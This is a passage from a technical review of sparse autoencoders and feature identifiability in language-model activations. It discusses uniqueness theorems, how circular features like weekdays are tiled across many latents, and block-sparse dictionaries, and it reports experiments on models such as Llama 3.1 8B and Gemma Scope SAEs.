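- It has fewer than M atoms and fewer than 2K active.

Their Theorem 1 states that if the code is K-rich, the only efficient dictionary that reproduces every activation exactly is the original one, up to the order of its atoms. For example, if the original has 100,000 atoms with at most 40 active on any input, a dictionary with 99,999 atoms must use at least 80 on some input. The theorem does not rule out larger dictionaries with 40 or more active atoms.

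This does not require the features to be independent. French text can mention Paris arbitrarily often, provided that French without Paris and Paris without French also occur in the required combinations. That removes one of the main obstacles to applying ISA to language. However, every combination has to occur, including combinations of features that exclude each other.

The proof relies on the fact that finitely many smaller subspaces cannot cover a larger one. Take any K atoms of A. Every activation built from them also has a code in the competing dictionary B, and only finitely many sets of B's atoms could form these codes. By richness, one of these sets must span the whole K-dimensional space of the original atoms, so B's codes cannot all use fewer than K atoms. If B has the same size and sparsity as A, the sets of K atoms in the two dictionaries pair off so that paired sets have the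 same span. When two sets in A share exactly one atom, their spans intersect in a line. The spans of the paired sets in B intersect in the same line, which must be the direction of one of B's atoms. For smaller dictionaries, Peng and colleagues use a matching argument from graph theory. They also provide a version of their results verified with the proof checker Lean.

### A circular feature fails the richness condition

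The proof finds directions by intersecting subspaces. This works only if each atom is sometimes active without each of the others, and a circular feature does not meet this condition.

If θ varies continuously in the weekday plane, the coordinates cos θ and sin θ along the axes u and w are both nonzero except at four isolated angles. Apart from those angles, every set of active atoms contains both u and w or neither, so the code is not rich. Intersecting these sets can isolate the plane but not a line within it. The lack of richness matters because rotating u and w by 20 degrees gives another exact dictionary with the same number of atoms and the same number active.

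One detail needs care, since Peng and colleagues do not allow negative values and cos θ and sin θ change sign. Their assumptions in fact exclude a circle centered at zero if it ever appears by itself. The codes of two opposite points would add up to a nonzero code that the dictionary maps to zero, which the lower isometry condition forbids. A circle whose center lies away from zero is allowed. Suppose that every weekday also contributes a fixed vector v at right angles to the plane, so that the total contribution is v + cos θ·u + sin θ·w. Three atoms proportional to

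v + 4(cos φ·u + sin φ·w), with φ = 0°, 120° and 240°

reproduce it with the weights 1/3 + (1/6)·cos(θ − φ), apart from the scaling to length one. These weights always lie between 1/6 and 1/2, so all three atoms are active at every angle. Adding any constant to the three values of φ gives an equally good dictionary. The activations determine the three-dimensional subspace but not the atoms.

Peng and colleagues do not draw this conclusion, but one of their remarks supports it. They explain that their other theorems need assumptions about the data because two features that always occur together would be impossible to disentangle. Their uniqueness theorem assumes that each direction varies separately from the others. The two sides disagree about whether this is true of weekdays, so the theorem cannot be used to argue that features are single directions.

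They also reply to the evidence for circles. In an SAE trained on a Gemini embedding model, they picked out twelve latents related to months and plotted only the latents' values on the 366 dates of the year, ignoring the directions of the atoms. The values alone reproduced the structure visible in the embeddings. On this view, a ring can arise because single-direction features are active in overlapping stretches of the year. This explanation is coherent, but on those 366 inputs the twelve values depend on the date and don't vary freely. The theorem could establish the twelve directions only if other text combined the months in all the ways it requires.

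If the network uses only seven points on the weekday circle rather than a continuum, every weekday contribution lies on one of seven rays, whatever its strength. Seven atoms, with one active at a time, then reproduce the contributions exactly and more sparsely than two coordinates would. But any three atoms in a plane are linearly dependent, so the seven-atom dictionary fails the lower isometry condition when K is 2 or more, and the theorem's guarantee doesn't cover it either.

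### What trained SAEs provably recover

Theorem 1 concerns exact dictionaries, whereas an SAE has a limited number of latents and leaves some error. The second theorem of Peng and colleagues covers dictionaries that are too small. It assumes that exactly K features are active on each input and that, whenever one feature is active, any given other feature has at least some fixed probability of being absent. Let pᵢ be the frequency of feature i, and T(m) the summed frequency of all features outside the m most common. Then any dictionary with m atoms, at most K of them active, whose error is within a constant factor of the best possible comes close to every atom with

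pᵢ ≥ C·T(m)

for some constant C. Larger dictionaries thus recover more and more of the common features. The guarantee is weak, though. If the frequency of the i-th most common feature falls off as 1/i², it covers a number of features on the order of √m, and Peng and colleagues recovered many more than that in simulations.

They also treat hierarchies, in which a specific feature such as "poodle" never occurs without a general one such as "dog". There they prove that suitable latents become active on nearly the right inputs, but not that the atoms are right. The directions really are ambiguous, because for any λ ≥ 0

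z_dog·a_dog + z_poodle·a_poodle = (z_dog + λz_poodle)·a_dog + z_poodle·(a_poodle − λa_dog)

Both sides have the same latents active on the same inputs, but the poodle atom points in a different direction on each. Even a one-sided dependence between two features leaves a direction undetermined.

Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2025) proved in *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* that n nearly orthogonal features are identifiable up to small errors, without knowing n in advance, if only a bounded number are active at once and their co-occurrence is low. Another dictionary may split a feature into several atoms, but these must add up to nearly the original direction. Low co-occurrence means that among the inputs containing one feature, the share that also contain any particular other feature is far below 1/√n, which is 1 percent for 10,000 features. The share of texts mentioning Paris that are in French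 is surely higher, and for the two coordinates of a circle the share is practically 100 percent.

Besides showing that the features are identifiable, Chen and colleagues proved that a training procedure finds them. Their algorithm adjusts each latent's bias to control how often the latent is active. The proof covers a simplified version with fixed biases and shows that, for every feature, some latent's weights converge to nearly the correct direction within a bounded number of steps. It assumes random feature directions, features of roughly equal frequency and a very large number of latents. In a simulation with 256 features in 48 dimensions, three active at a time, recovery fell sharply as co-occurrence approached 1/√256, or about 6 percent.

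Even an SAE with the right feature directions can return the wrong feature values. In *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied SAEs whose encoder is the transpose of the decoder, with no bias and no sparsity penalty. Under certain assumptions about the geometry, they found that the true feature directions minimize the reconstruction error, but the latents are often too small or zero. In one of their examples, three features have the values 0.5, 1.0 and 0.8, and the last two point in opposite directions. The SAE returns 0.5, 0.2 and 0. This error is partly due to the example itself, since the activation contains only the difference of the last two values and no method could recover both. Cui and colleagues prove full recovery in the limit of extreme sparsity, when practically every input contains at most one feature.

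In *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) call an SAE identifiable if independent training runs give nearly the same atoms and codes. They prove that stable atoms do not guarantee stable codes, because some dictionaries allow a second encoder that is just as accurate but activates different atoms on some inputs. They also prove that two SAEs agree closely on both atoms and codes if their reconstruction errors are small on almost every input, an isometry condition holds for the combinations of atoms that actually occur, and the codes are varied enough. The last condition requires, among other things, that no two atoms always occur together, which again excludes a circle.

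Nelson and colleagues compare artificial data that fit the model with real activations. On artificial data from 4,096 random directions in 768 dimensions, their most expressive encoder produced almost identical codes in different runs. The overlap between the sets of active atoms (the number shared divided by the number active in either run) was 0.997. The same method reached only 0.38 on Pythia-160M, a small language model, and 0.36 on the vision model DINOv2. An ordinary SAE that keeps the k largest latents reached 0.40 on Pythia-160M, although matched atoms from different runs had an average cosine similarity of 0.81. They attribute the expressive encoder's poor results on real activations to optimization difficulties, but the activations may also not be sparse sums of separately varying directions. The experiments do not distinguish between these explanations. The SAEs were also not close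 to the small-error case that the theorem describes, since their squared errors were 0.15 to 0.24 on inputs of length one.

### Sparse blocks

Block sparsity limits the number of active subspaces and leaves the coordinates inside each one free. The conditions for reading off the active subspaces closely resemble those for directions. Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, measure the overlap of two subspaces by their *coherence* μ, the largest inner product between a unit vector from one and a unit vector from the other. For s active blocks they adopt a condition from earlier work on block-sparse signals:

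s < (1 + 1/μ)/2

A short calculation shows why it suffices. The condition is the same as (2s − 1)μ < 1. If m₁, …, m₂ₛ are contributions from 2s different blocks, then bounding each inner product by μ gives

‖m₁ + … + m₂ₛ‖² ≥ (1 − (2s − 1)μ)·(‖m₁‖² + … + ‖m₂ₛ‖²)

The right-hand side is positive unless every contribution is zero, so nonzero contributions from 2s blocks cannot sum to zero. Two different choices of s blocks and contributions therefore cannot produce the same activation. A coherence of 0.1 allows up to five active blocks, and 0.01 allows up to fifty.

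Overlap within a block does not count. If each of the seven weekdays on the circle has its own atom, some pairs have inner products of −0.90, and the same formula with blocks of size one gives s < 1.06, which allows only one active atom in the entire dictionary. If the days share a plane, only the plane's overlap with other subspaces matters. The condition is a worst-case guarantee, however, and recovery often succeeds when the condition is not met.

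This again assumes that the subspaces are known. The intersection argument of Peng and colleagues can be adapted to learning them, at least when all blocks have the same known dimension b. Assume that at most s blocks are active, that any 2s blocks are linearly independent, and that the codes for every set of s blocks are too varied to fit into finitely many smaller subspaces (the richness condition). Each set of s blocks must then have the same span as some set of s blocks in any competing dictionary with the same number and size of blocks. The spans of two sets that share only one block intersect in exactly that block, so the subspaces are unique up to order. A continuous circle meets the richness condition because no finite number of lines covers it, whereas seven fixed points on a circle do not.

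In real networks, the block size b is unknown. As in ISA, merged blocks fit the data equally well, so b must be chosen by a rule such as Theis's preference for the smallest possible blocks. For trained models, Dalili and Mahdavi prove that their block-based SAE recovers the right subspace in an idealized setting with only one feature.

*Structuring Sparsity* (Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) instead derives the block penalty from assumptions about the data. It starts from the sum of subspaces, with added Gaussian noise of variance σ² in each dimension. Each block has a *spike-and-slab* prior, a standard way to describe quantities that are usually zero. The block is off with probability 1 − p, which makes all its coordinates zero, and on with probability p, in which case its coordinates are equally likely to lie anywhere in a ball of volume V.

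Switching on a block therefore replaces a factor of 1 − p in the prior by p/V, wherever in the ball the coordinates lie. Taking the negative logarithm of prior times likelihood and multiplying by σ² shows that the most probable code minimizes

½‖x − Σ V_g f_g‖² + λ·(number of active blocks), with λ = σ²·log(V(1 − p)/p)

where V_g is the matrix for block g, with orthonormal columns, and f_g its coordinates, as in the earlier sum of subspaces. As an example, suppose that planes are active 1 percent of the time, with coordinates up to length 2 and σ² = 0.1. Then V is 12.6 and λ is about 0.71, so a plane is worth switching on if it lowers the squared error by more than 1.43. Using both of its coordinates costs no more than using one.

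The derivation matches a penalty to an assumption, so it should not count as evidence that the assumption is true. The prior already assumes the blocks, the dictionary is fixed throughout, and with blocks of size one the same algebra gives a penalty on the number of active atoms. The prior also describes a circle only roughly, since a circle's points all lie on the edge of a disk and none lie inside it.

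### Which differences count

The block penalty depends only on which blocks are active, and its prior is the same in every direction. Rotating a block's axes and coordinates together, as with the weekday plane, therefore changes neither the activation nor the penalty. Fel and colleagues conclude that the unit is the subspace rather than any particular basis for it.

A penalty on individual coordinates depends on the axes. A point at (1, 0) has |f₁| + |f₂| = 1, and after a rotation by 45 degrees the sum is about 1.41. But the penalty can select axes only if its average over the data is lower for some axes than for others. For points spread evenly around a unit circle, the average of |cos θ| + |sin θ| is 4/π, or about 1.27, for every pair of perpendicular axes. So with only two perpendicular atoms for the plane, neither the ordinary sparsity penalty nor the block penalty changes under rotation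 for these points.

Two training runs that return different axes for the same plane have therefore found the same subspace but different directions. In *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (September 2026), Yao, Li and Liu argued that a claim about linear representations is incomplete until it states which transformations count as changes of description. In their framework, a one-dimensional feature is a line and a k-dimensional feature is a k-dimensional subspace, which are different mathematical objects. They note that any invertible change of coordinates in a dictionary's latents leaves the reconstruction unchanged if the atoms change to match. A penalty on each coordinate allows only reordering and sign changes. By the same reasoning, the block penalty allows only reordering the blocks and rotating or reflecting the coordinates within each block.

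The choice also affects the recovery conditions. Yao and colleagues note that invertible linear maps of the activation space preserve linear dependence but not angles. Whitening therefore leaves a dictionary's spark unchanged but can change its coherence and isometry constant. Whether a dictionary is "incoherent enough" depends on how the activations are scaled, so researchers who report this need to state which scaling they used.

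The table compares the assumptions and results for exact, noise-free data.

| Method | Main assumptions | What the data determine | What stays ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICA | Independent sources, at most one Gaussian; invertible mixture | Directions and source values | Order, sign and scale |
| Overcomplete ICA | Independent non-Gaussian sources; no two directions proportional | Directions | Order, sign and scale; the source values on a given input |
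| ISA | Independent, irreducible groups; finite covariance; invertible mixture | Subspaces and their dimensions | Order; any invertible map inside a group; divisions of the Gaussian part |
| Sparse directions | At most K active; any 2K atoms independent; every combination of K occurs with freely varying values | Directions and values, among dictionaries of the same size and sparsity | Order; also sign if values may be negative |
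| Sparse blocks of equal, known size | At most s active; any 2s blocks independent; every combination of s occurs with enough variation | Subspaces and each block's contribution | Order; the basis inside each block |

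## What a sparse autoencoder does with a multidimensional feature

The uniqueness theorems for sparse directions don't cover circular features, but an SAE still has to reconstruct them if the network uses them. It usually has far more atoms than it needs to span, for example, the plane that represents the days of the week, and the number of atoms that lie in that plane depends on the training objective.

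### The unit circle by hand

Suppose a feature contributes a point (cos θ, sin θ) on the unit circle, with every angle equally likely, and only one atom may be active at a time. The best approximation to the point is its projection onto the atom's line, which leaves an error of sin φ, where φ is the angle between the point and the line. To keep the error at or below 0.1, φ can be at most 5.7 degrees. Each line crosses the circle twice and so covers two arcs of 11.5 degrees, so covering the full circle takes 16 lines. In an ordinary SAE, the latents cannot be negative, so each atom covers only one arc and 32 atoms are needed.

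If two atoms can be active at once and their coefficients can be positive or negative, two atoms are enough to reproduce the circle exactly. If coefficients must be non-negative, it takes three atoms spaced 120 degrees apart, so that every point lies between two neighboring atoms. Accuracy alone therefore does not require an SAE to use 32 atoms for a circle.

The reason is the L1 sparsity penalty, which is the sum of the latents' absolute values. If N atoms are spaced evenly around the circle, with neighbors an angle δ apart, the two nearest atoms can reconstruct each point exactly. For a point at angle φ from one of them, that atom's coefficient is sin(δ − φ)/sin δ and the other's is sin φ/sin δ. The sum of the two coefficients, averaged over all points, is tan(δ/2)/(δ/2), with δ in radians.

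| Atoms on the circle | Angle between neighbors | Average L1 cost | Reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 90° | 1.273 | 0 |
| 8 | 45° | 1.055 | 0 |
| 16 | 22.5° | 1.013 | 0 |
| 32 | 11.25° | 1.003 | 0 |

The four atoms in the first row are the two axes and their opposites, and their penalty is the 4/π from the previous section. The penalty can't fall below 1, because atoms have length one and a chain of scaled atoms from the origin to the point is at least as long as the straight line. The two lengths are equal only if an atom points exactly at the point. The penalty therefore favors *tiling*, in which many atoms share the circle and each is active on a short stretch of it. But the benefit of adding atoms shrinks fast, since each doubling of their number removes at least three quarters of the remaining excess over 1.

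### How the number of atoms grows with dimension

Dalili and Mahdavi generalized the first calculation, the one with a cap on the number of active atoms. Consider a feature in a d-dimensional subspace, with values of length t. If at most k atoms may be active, with k smaller than d, and the error must stay below ε for every value, then the dictionary needs at least

C·(t/ε)^((d − k)/k)

atoms, where C does not depend on ε. For the circle with one active atom the exponent is 1. The exact count there is about 1.57/ε, which means 16 lines for an error of 0.1 and 158 for 0.01. For a six-dimensional feature, halving the error multiplies the bound by 32 if one atom may be active, by 4 if two may be, and by 2 if three may be. Once six may be active, a basis of six atoms gives zero error and the problem disappears.

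The proof compares the area occupied by the feature's values with the area the dictionary can cover. Any k atoms span a subspace, and the points of the sphere within a small angle β of that subspace form a band whose area is at most proportional to β^(d − k). A dictionary of N atoms has at most kN^k sets of k or fewer atoms, and the bands from these sets must together cover all the feature's values. If these values occupy a fixed area, N^k must grow at least as fast as (1/β)^(d − k), and taking the k-th root gives the bound.

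The values occupy a fixed area only because Dalili and Mahdavi assume what they call *local richness*, meaning that at length t, the feature takes every value in some small patch of the sphere in its subspace. A continuous circle satisfies this because its patch is an arc, but seven fixed points, one for each weekday, do not. A curve that winds through ten dimensions doesn't satisfy it either, because a curve has no area on a sphere of that dimension. The number of atoms such a curve needs grows only in proportion to 1/ε. The steep exponents therefore apply to features that vary freely in many directions, but most of the examples found in language models so far are curves.

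A second restriction is that when Dalili and Mahdavi extend the bound to activations that contain several features and noise, k becomes the number of active atoms for the whole activation. SAEs for language models commonly allow 50 or 100 active latents, far more than the two dimensions of a weekday plane, so the bound doesn't force them to split the plane. Splitting could still help, because an SAE that uses one active latent for the weekday instead of two can use another for something else.

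### Why the L1 penalty rewards extra atoms

The second result concerns the penalty and doesn't require a cap on active atoms. It addresses whether adding another atom in the feature's subspace would lower the loss when the dictionary already contains perpendicular axes for that subspace.

Suppose a dictionary has one atom along each axis of a plane, the error term is half the squared error, and the penalty weight λ is 0.1. For the point (0.8, 0.6), the penalty shrinks each coefficient by 0.1, so the best code is (0.7, 0.5) and the residual is (0.1, 0.1). A new unit-length atom along the diagonal has an inner product of 0.141 with this residual, so giving it a small coefficient c lowers the error term by about 0.141c and adds only 0.1c to the penalty. In general, a new atom with coordinates v₁, …, v_d along the axes has an inner product of λ(|v₁| + … + |v_d|) with the residual of any point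 whose coordinates are large enough and match the atom's in sign. This exceeds λ for every unit vector except those along the axes.

If the feature's values are spread evenly over the sphere and λ is smaller than t/√d, any additional direction in the subspace therefore lowers the average loss, even though the axes already span the subspace. For the unit circle with λ = 0.1, adding the diagonal atom lowers the average loss from about 0.118 to 0.109. Dalili and Mahdavi also prove that a dictionary whose spare atoms are copies of the axes is not at a local minimum, because rotating a copy by an arbitrarily small angle lowers the loss.

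The analysis chooses the best code for each input separately, and a trained encoder can at best match this. Dorrell (2026) made the same idealization in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* and reached a broader conclusion without assuming anything about how the data arose. As the dictionary widens, the optimal L1 solution keeps refining its atoms until every ray that contains data has its own atom.

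An L1 SAE can also split a plane into many atoms when the plane contains two separate features, which weakens any inference from split atoms to subspaces. Suppose two unrelated one-dimensional features have perpendicular directions and are both active at strength 1. Using one atom for each feature gives a total L1 penalty of 2, whereas using a single atom along the diagonal gives 1.41. An SAE with enough spare atoms would therefore lower its penalty by splitting the plane, just as it does by tiling a circle.

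Dalili and Mahdavi point out that the L1 result does not cover TopK SAEs, which keep the k largest latents and do not penalize their size. Their own TopK experiments gave mixed results. In one, they built 768-dimensional activations by summing four of 256 known features, each with 1 to 16 dimensions, and trained dictionaries of 4,096 atoms. With 64 latents active, the SAE used about two atoms per dimension, or 8 for a four-dimensional feature and 32 for a sixteen-dimensional one. A basis requires two atoms per dimension if coefficients cannot be negative. With 32 active, the SAE represented the smaller features much as before, but it spread the sixteen-dimensional ones over 647 atoms on average, and the share of their variance that it explained fell from 93 to 47 percent. Four such features together have 64 coordinates, twice the number of active latents.

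The other experiment used a single circle in 64 dimensions and a TopK SAE with 256 atoms, four of them active on each input. That is more than enough for a basis, yet the latents were still active on separate stretches of the circle. So extra capacity does not always prevent tiling, at least when there are no other features for the spare atoms to represent.

### Competition for latents

In a real SAE other features do compete, and atoms spent on tiling one feature are missing elsewhere. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, asked when this becomes a serious problem. They assumed that every latent serves a single feature and that the features' subspaces are orthogonal, so that training amounts to dividing N latents among the features. The best division minimizes

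p₁L(n₁) + p₂L(n₂) + p₃L(n₃) + …

where pᵢ is the frequency of the i-th most common feature, nᵢ is the number of latents assigned to it, and L(n) is the loss that remains on a feature with n latents.

If each feature needs exactly one latent, N latents go to the N most common features. To model tiling, Michaud and colleagues let the loss on a feature fall gradually with the number of latents n assigned to it, as n^(−β), and let feature frequency fall with rank i, as i^(−(1 + α)). A small β means that the loss keeps falling slowly as more latents tile the feature, and a large α means that frequency drops steeply with rank. At the optimum, one more latent would reduce the overall loss by the same amount whichever feature it went to, so nᵢ is proportional to i^(−γ) with γ = (1 + α)/(1 + β).

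If α is smaller than β, the number of features with a latent grows in proportion to N. If β is smaller than α, the most common features keep a fixed share of the latents no matter how large the SAE is, and the number of features with a latent grows only as N^((1 + β)/(1 + α)). For example, with α = 0.5 and β = 0.05, the most common feature would take about a third of all latents, and an SAE ten times larger would have latents for only five times as many features.

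A single manifold feature can take up most of an SAE's latents. Michaud and colleagues ran a numerical simulation in which only the most common feature was a manifold and every other feature needed one latent. With α = 0.5 and β far smaller, an SAE with 100 million latents found only 3 million features, and the other 97 million latents tiled the manifold. The simulation computes the best allocation under the model's assumptions and does not train an SAE.

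To find realistic values of β, they trained small L1 SAEs on points from single spheres. On the circle, the loss leveled off after a few dozen latents, consistent with the quickly shrinking gains in the table above. On spheres in six to eight dimensions, the loss kept falling up to at least 10,000 latents, with β around 0.05. The danger therefore comes mainly from features with many dimensions, and the circles of weekdays and months should be fairly harmless.

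Their estimates of α are more speculative. If the rate at which language models improve with size reflects how often features occur, it suggests an α between 0.07 and 0.34. They also measured how often latents are active in Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models. These frequencies fell with rank as a power law, with exponents between −0.57 and −0.74, which they took to imply an α of 0.5 to 0.7. But the exponent in their formula is −(1 + α), so these exponents would make α negative, which suggests the harmless regime. The frequencies of latents may also differ from those of features, for example because of tiling.

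### Features that vary in strength

The spheres in these tests were hollow, so every point had the same length. Michaud and colleagues repeated the training with points whose lengths varied between 0.5 and 2, as they would if a feature could be weakly or strongly present. The SAEs then stopped tiling, and their loss leveled off at about two latents per dimension, one for each direction along each axis. A second type of SAE, with a different activation function and penalty, behaved the same way. Michaud and colleagues consider this the strongest argument against the bad regime, because Engels and colleagues had observed such variation in real features.

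The L1 penalty cannot explain the change, because doubling a point's length doubles the penalty on every exact code for it, so a fine tiling still has a lower penalty than a basis at every length. The encoder is a more likely explanation, because it computes each latent from one weighted sum and a fixed threshold. Suppose a latent is active when the activation's component along some direction exceeds 0.95. On a unit circle, it is active for points within 18 degrees of that direction. For points of length 2 it is active within 62 degrees, and for points of length 0.5 it is never active. A single threshold therefore can't pick out a narrow range of angles at all lengths. A TopK encoder compares latents with one another, so it can separate points by angle whatever their length. Bhalla and colleagues observed this difference in SAEs trained on a language model. In the space around the weekday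 circle, the latents' regions were wedges for TopK SAEs and had straight boundaries for L1 SAEs. Michaud and colleagues did not report the test with varying lengths for TopK SAEs.

They also looked for traces of tiling in real SAEs. If a thousand atoms shared one plane, neighbors would be about a third of a degree apart, with a cosine similarity above 0.9999. In the Gemma Scope SAEs they examined, few atoms had a neighbor nearly that close. Some of these SAEs had 10 to 100 atoms whose similarity to their nearest neighbor exceeded 0.97, but in the one they checked, the neighbor in each such pair was never active. An SAE for the vision model Inception-v1 had many more close pairs, which could be tiles or duplicates. This check is weakest for higher-dimensional features, which matter most, because ten thousand atoms on a sphere in eight dimensions can all be tens of degrees apart.

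In *The Geometric Wall*, Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026) approached the question by measuring the reconstruction error of 844 Gemma Scope SAEs from every layer of two models. They found that widening the dictionary reduces the error faster in some layers than in others, and that the dimension and curvature of a layer's activations predict this rate more reliably than the layer's depth does. In tests on 150 artificial manifolds, dimension governed how fast the error fell, and curvature governed how much error remained at the largest width. These results fit the idea that SAEs approximate curved features piece by piece. However, the researchers measured the geometry of each layer as a whole, so their results don't show whether individual features take up many latents. Michaud and colleagues say they have not settled which regime real SAEs are in.

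### Capture, shattering and dilution

Bhalla and colleagues distinguish three ways an SAE can represent a manifold in a k-dimensional subspace. In *capture*, one fixed group of at most k atoms reconstructs every point. In *shattering*, different regions of the manifold use almost entirely different atoms, so moving along it turns one atom off and the next one on. In *dilution*, the groups of active atoms overlap heavily between regions, but no group of k atoms reconstructs the whole manifold. Shattering and dilution are both forms of tiling. The four atoms in the first row of the table come closest to capture, but they exceed the limit of k because non-negative coefficients require a pair of opposite atoms for each axis.

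Their theorem gives conditions for capture. Suppose that k atoms of the dictionary span the manifold's subspace and that no two atoms in the dictionary have an inner product above μ in absolute value, where

μ < 1/(2k − 1)

If the reconstruction error on the manifold is small, an idealized encoder that selects atoms one by one captures the manifold with an error of the same order. The proof uses the fact that, under this condition, placing much weight on atoms outside the right group increases the error of any sparse code.

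For a plane the condition is μ < 1/3, which is strict. Any third atom in the plane would have an inner product above 0.5 with one of the first two, so the condition excludes every dictionary with more than two atoms there, even if the extra atoms are only the opposites of the axes. The theorem therefore assumes that no tiling has occurred. It shows that a suitable dictionary makes capture possible, but not that training produces one. For the L1 penalty, Dalili and Mahdavi's argument suggests that training often won't.

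To see what training produces, Bhalla and colleagues built 48 manifolds, six versions each of circles, spheres, tori, Möbius strips, Swiss rolls, helices, flat disks and line segments. They placed each manifold in a random subspace of a 128-dimensional space and scaled them all to the same average size. Each artificial activation was the sum of one point from each of four manifolds, plus a little noise. They trained TopK SAEs with 512 atoms on two million of these activations, with between 3 and 25 latents active. For each manifold, they then kept only as many atoms as its subspace has dimensions and measured how well these atoms alone reproduced its contribution.

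This score was highest when about four latents were active, which was also the number of manifolds present. It fell with fewer, as unrelated groups of atoms shared the manifolds. It also fell with many more, as redundant atoms were active at every point and diluted the representation.

The best setting can't have captured the manifolds fully, though. The subspaces have between one and four dimensions, so four manifolds have about ten coordinates on average, more than four latents can supply. In a separate analysis of which latents tend to be active together, the groups were clearest when 8 to 16 latents were active, which is closer to the number of coordinates. The test was also easier than the problem in a real network, because the 48 subspaces have about 126 dimensions in total and so fit into the space with almost no superposition.

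### Fragments in language models

For Llama 3.1 8B, Bhalla and colleagues trained SAEs of five types with 32,768 or 65,536 latents and kept those that explained more than 85 percent of the variance. They collected activations for concepts such as weekdays, years, ages, temperatures and colors, and again measured how much of each concept's geometry a limited number of atoms could reproduce. The reproduction kept improving as the number of atoms rose well past the dimension of the manifold, which they interpret as dilution. This comparison is harder to interpret than the artificial one because the true contribution of each concept is unknown. For example, the weekday prompts also mentioned times of day, so some of the additional atoms may have represented the time rather than the day.

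Individual latents were active on limited stretches of a manifold. For weekdays, each day had latents that activated most strongly on it. For years, most SAEs had some latents that activated on a particular final digit, once every ten years, and others that activated on a particular decade. Bhalla and colleagues count this as tiling of a single curve. But the final digit and the decade are also valid one-dimensional features, and we can't tell from the latents alone which description fits the network better.

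Dalili and Mahdavi found a similar group of 77 latents that responded selectively to the names of months in the SAE that Engels and colleagues had trained on Mistral 7B. Twelve of them dominated at different places around the ring. Across the whole dictionary, however, redundancy was typically modest. When they grouped atoms that point in similar directions, the median group had 1.7 atoms for every dimension needed to describe most of its variation, compared with 2.2 for a GPT-2 SAE and the dozens expected for a heavily tiled plane. A few very common features could still take up a great many atoms without much effect on the median, which is the problem case in the allocation model.

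Reconstruction error does not measure any of this. All four dictionaries in the table for the unit circle have zero error, although one has latents for two axes and their opposites and another has 32 narrow detectors. The Llama SAEs met the threshold for explained variance but still scattered their manifolds. Their individual latents also matched poorly between SAEs, but their codes for points on any one manifold agreed closely, so the geometry was present in the latents taken together.

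Counting latents doesn't show whether the unit is a subspace or a set of single directions either, because an L1 penalty can reward extra latents both for a circle and for two independent directions. Block dictionaries remove the reward for splitting a feature within a block, but *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers* (2026) reports that features still split across blocks, even in artificial data without correlations.

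## Methods that recover subspaces, tested where the answer is known

When an SAE splits a circle across many latents, researchers can try to reconstruct it afterwards by identifying which latents belong to it. Alternatively, they can train a dictionary of subspaces from the start. Nobody knows the true features of a real network, so researchers test both approaches on artificial activations built from features they chose.

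### Grouping latents after training

Perhaps the simplest way to find related latents is to compare their atoms' directions. Engels and colleagues found circles in language models by clustering similar atoms, but Bhalla and colleagues argue that similarity can miss a manifold. If an SAE captures the weekday plane with two perpendicular atoms, their cosine similarity is zero, as it would be for two unrelated atoms. If seven atoms are spaced around the circle instead, only those for neighboring days are similar, so a clustering method must link neighbors one by one to find the whole circle.

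Bhalla and colleagues look instead at which latents are active together. Simple counts are misleading here. A latent that is active on almost every input coincides with all the others, and two latents can coincide merely because both depend on a third. Latents for "invoice" and "quarterly", for example, might both depend on one for business text. To correct for this, they use the *Ising model*, which comes from the physics of magnets. Let yᵢ be 1 when latent i is active and −1 when it is not. The model gives each pattern of active latents a probability proportional to

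exp(Σ hᵢyᵢ + Σ Jᵢⱼyᵢyⱼ)

where the second sum runs over all pairs. The number hᵢ accounts for how often latent i is active in general, and the *coupling* Jᵢⱼ for its direct link to latent j. With all other latents held fixed, the odds that latent i is active are exp(4Jᵢⱼ) times as high when latent j is active as when it is not. A coupling of 0.5 multiplies the odds by 7.4, and a coupling of −0.5 divides them by 7.4. The coupling is zero exactly when the two latents are independent given all the others, so "invoice" and "quarterly" would have none if the business latent fully explained their connection.

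The signs of the couplings depend on how the SAE represents the manifold. If it captures the manifold, the same atoms are active at every point and their couplings are positive. If it shatters the manifold, different atoms are active at different points and their couplings are negative. Dilution produces both positive and negative couplings.

Fitting the model exactly would require summing over every possible pattern, and 512 latents have 2⁵¹² of them. Bhalla and colleagues instead choose h and J so that the state of each latent is as predictable as possible from the states of the others. They then search for groups of latents with strong positive or negative couplings, and check whether the latent values in each group vary mainly along a few directions. On the 48 artificial manifolds from the previous section, this method recovered groups that matched the true manifolds and reproduced their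 shapes, even where the SAE had not captured them.

They also compared five measures of relatedness on nine latents from Llama 3.1 8B, three each for colors, weekdays and temperature. The Ising couplings separated the three concepts cleanly, and cosine similarity did not. But the probability that one latent is active given that another is worked about as well, so this small test doesn't show that the Ising model is necessary.

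Bhalla and colleagues describe such grouping as a workaround until better dictionaries exist, because diluted latents do not form clear groups. The model also removes only links that other latents explain, so two features stay coupled if they occur together for a reason that no latent represents.

### Selecting whole blocks

In June 2026, Fel and colleagues introduced three *block-sparse featurizers*, which learn subspaces during training. Each rebuilds an activation as

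x̂ = V₁f₁ + V₂f₂ + V₃f₃ + …

with only a few nonzero terms. All blocks have the same number of coordinates, b, which the researcher chooses. The three methods implement the block-sparse prior discussed earlier and differ in how they compute the coordinates and decide which blocks are active. None of them uses a ReLU. Coordinates that could not be negative would confine a block with two perpendicular vectors to a quarter of its plane.

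The "vanilla" version is closest to a TopK SAE. Its encoder computes all the coordinates as Wx + b₀, where b₀ is a learned offset, and divides them into blocks. It calculates the length of each block's coordinate vector, keeps the k blocks with the longest vectors and sets the other blocks to zero. Suppose k is 1 and two blocks have the coordinates (0.8, 0.6) and (0.9, 0). Their lengths are 1 and 0.9, so the method keeps both coordinates of the first block, even though the largest single coordinate is in the second. Training minimizes reconstruction error, and the encoder and decoder can learn different weights.

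The Grassmannian version has no separate encoder. (The Grassmannian is the set of all subspaces of a given dimension.) Each Vg has perpendicular columns of length one, and the coordinates are

f_g = γ·V_gᵀx

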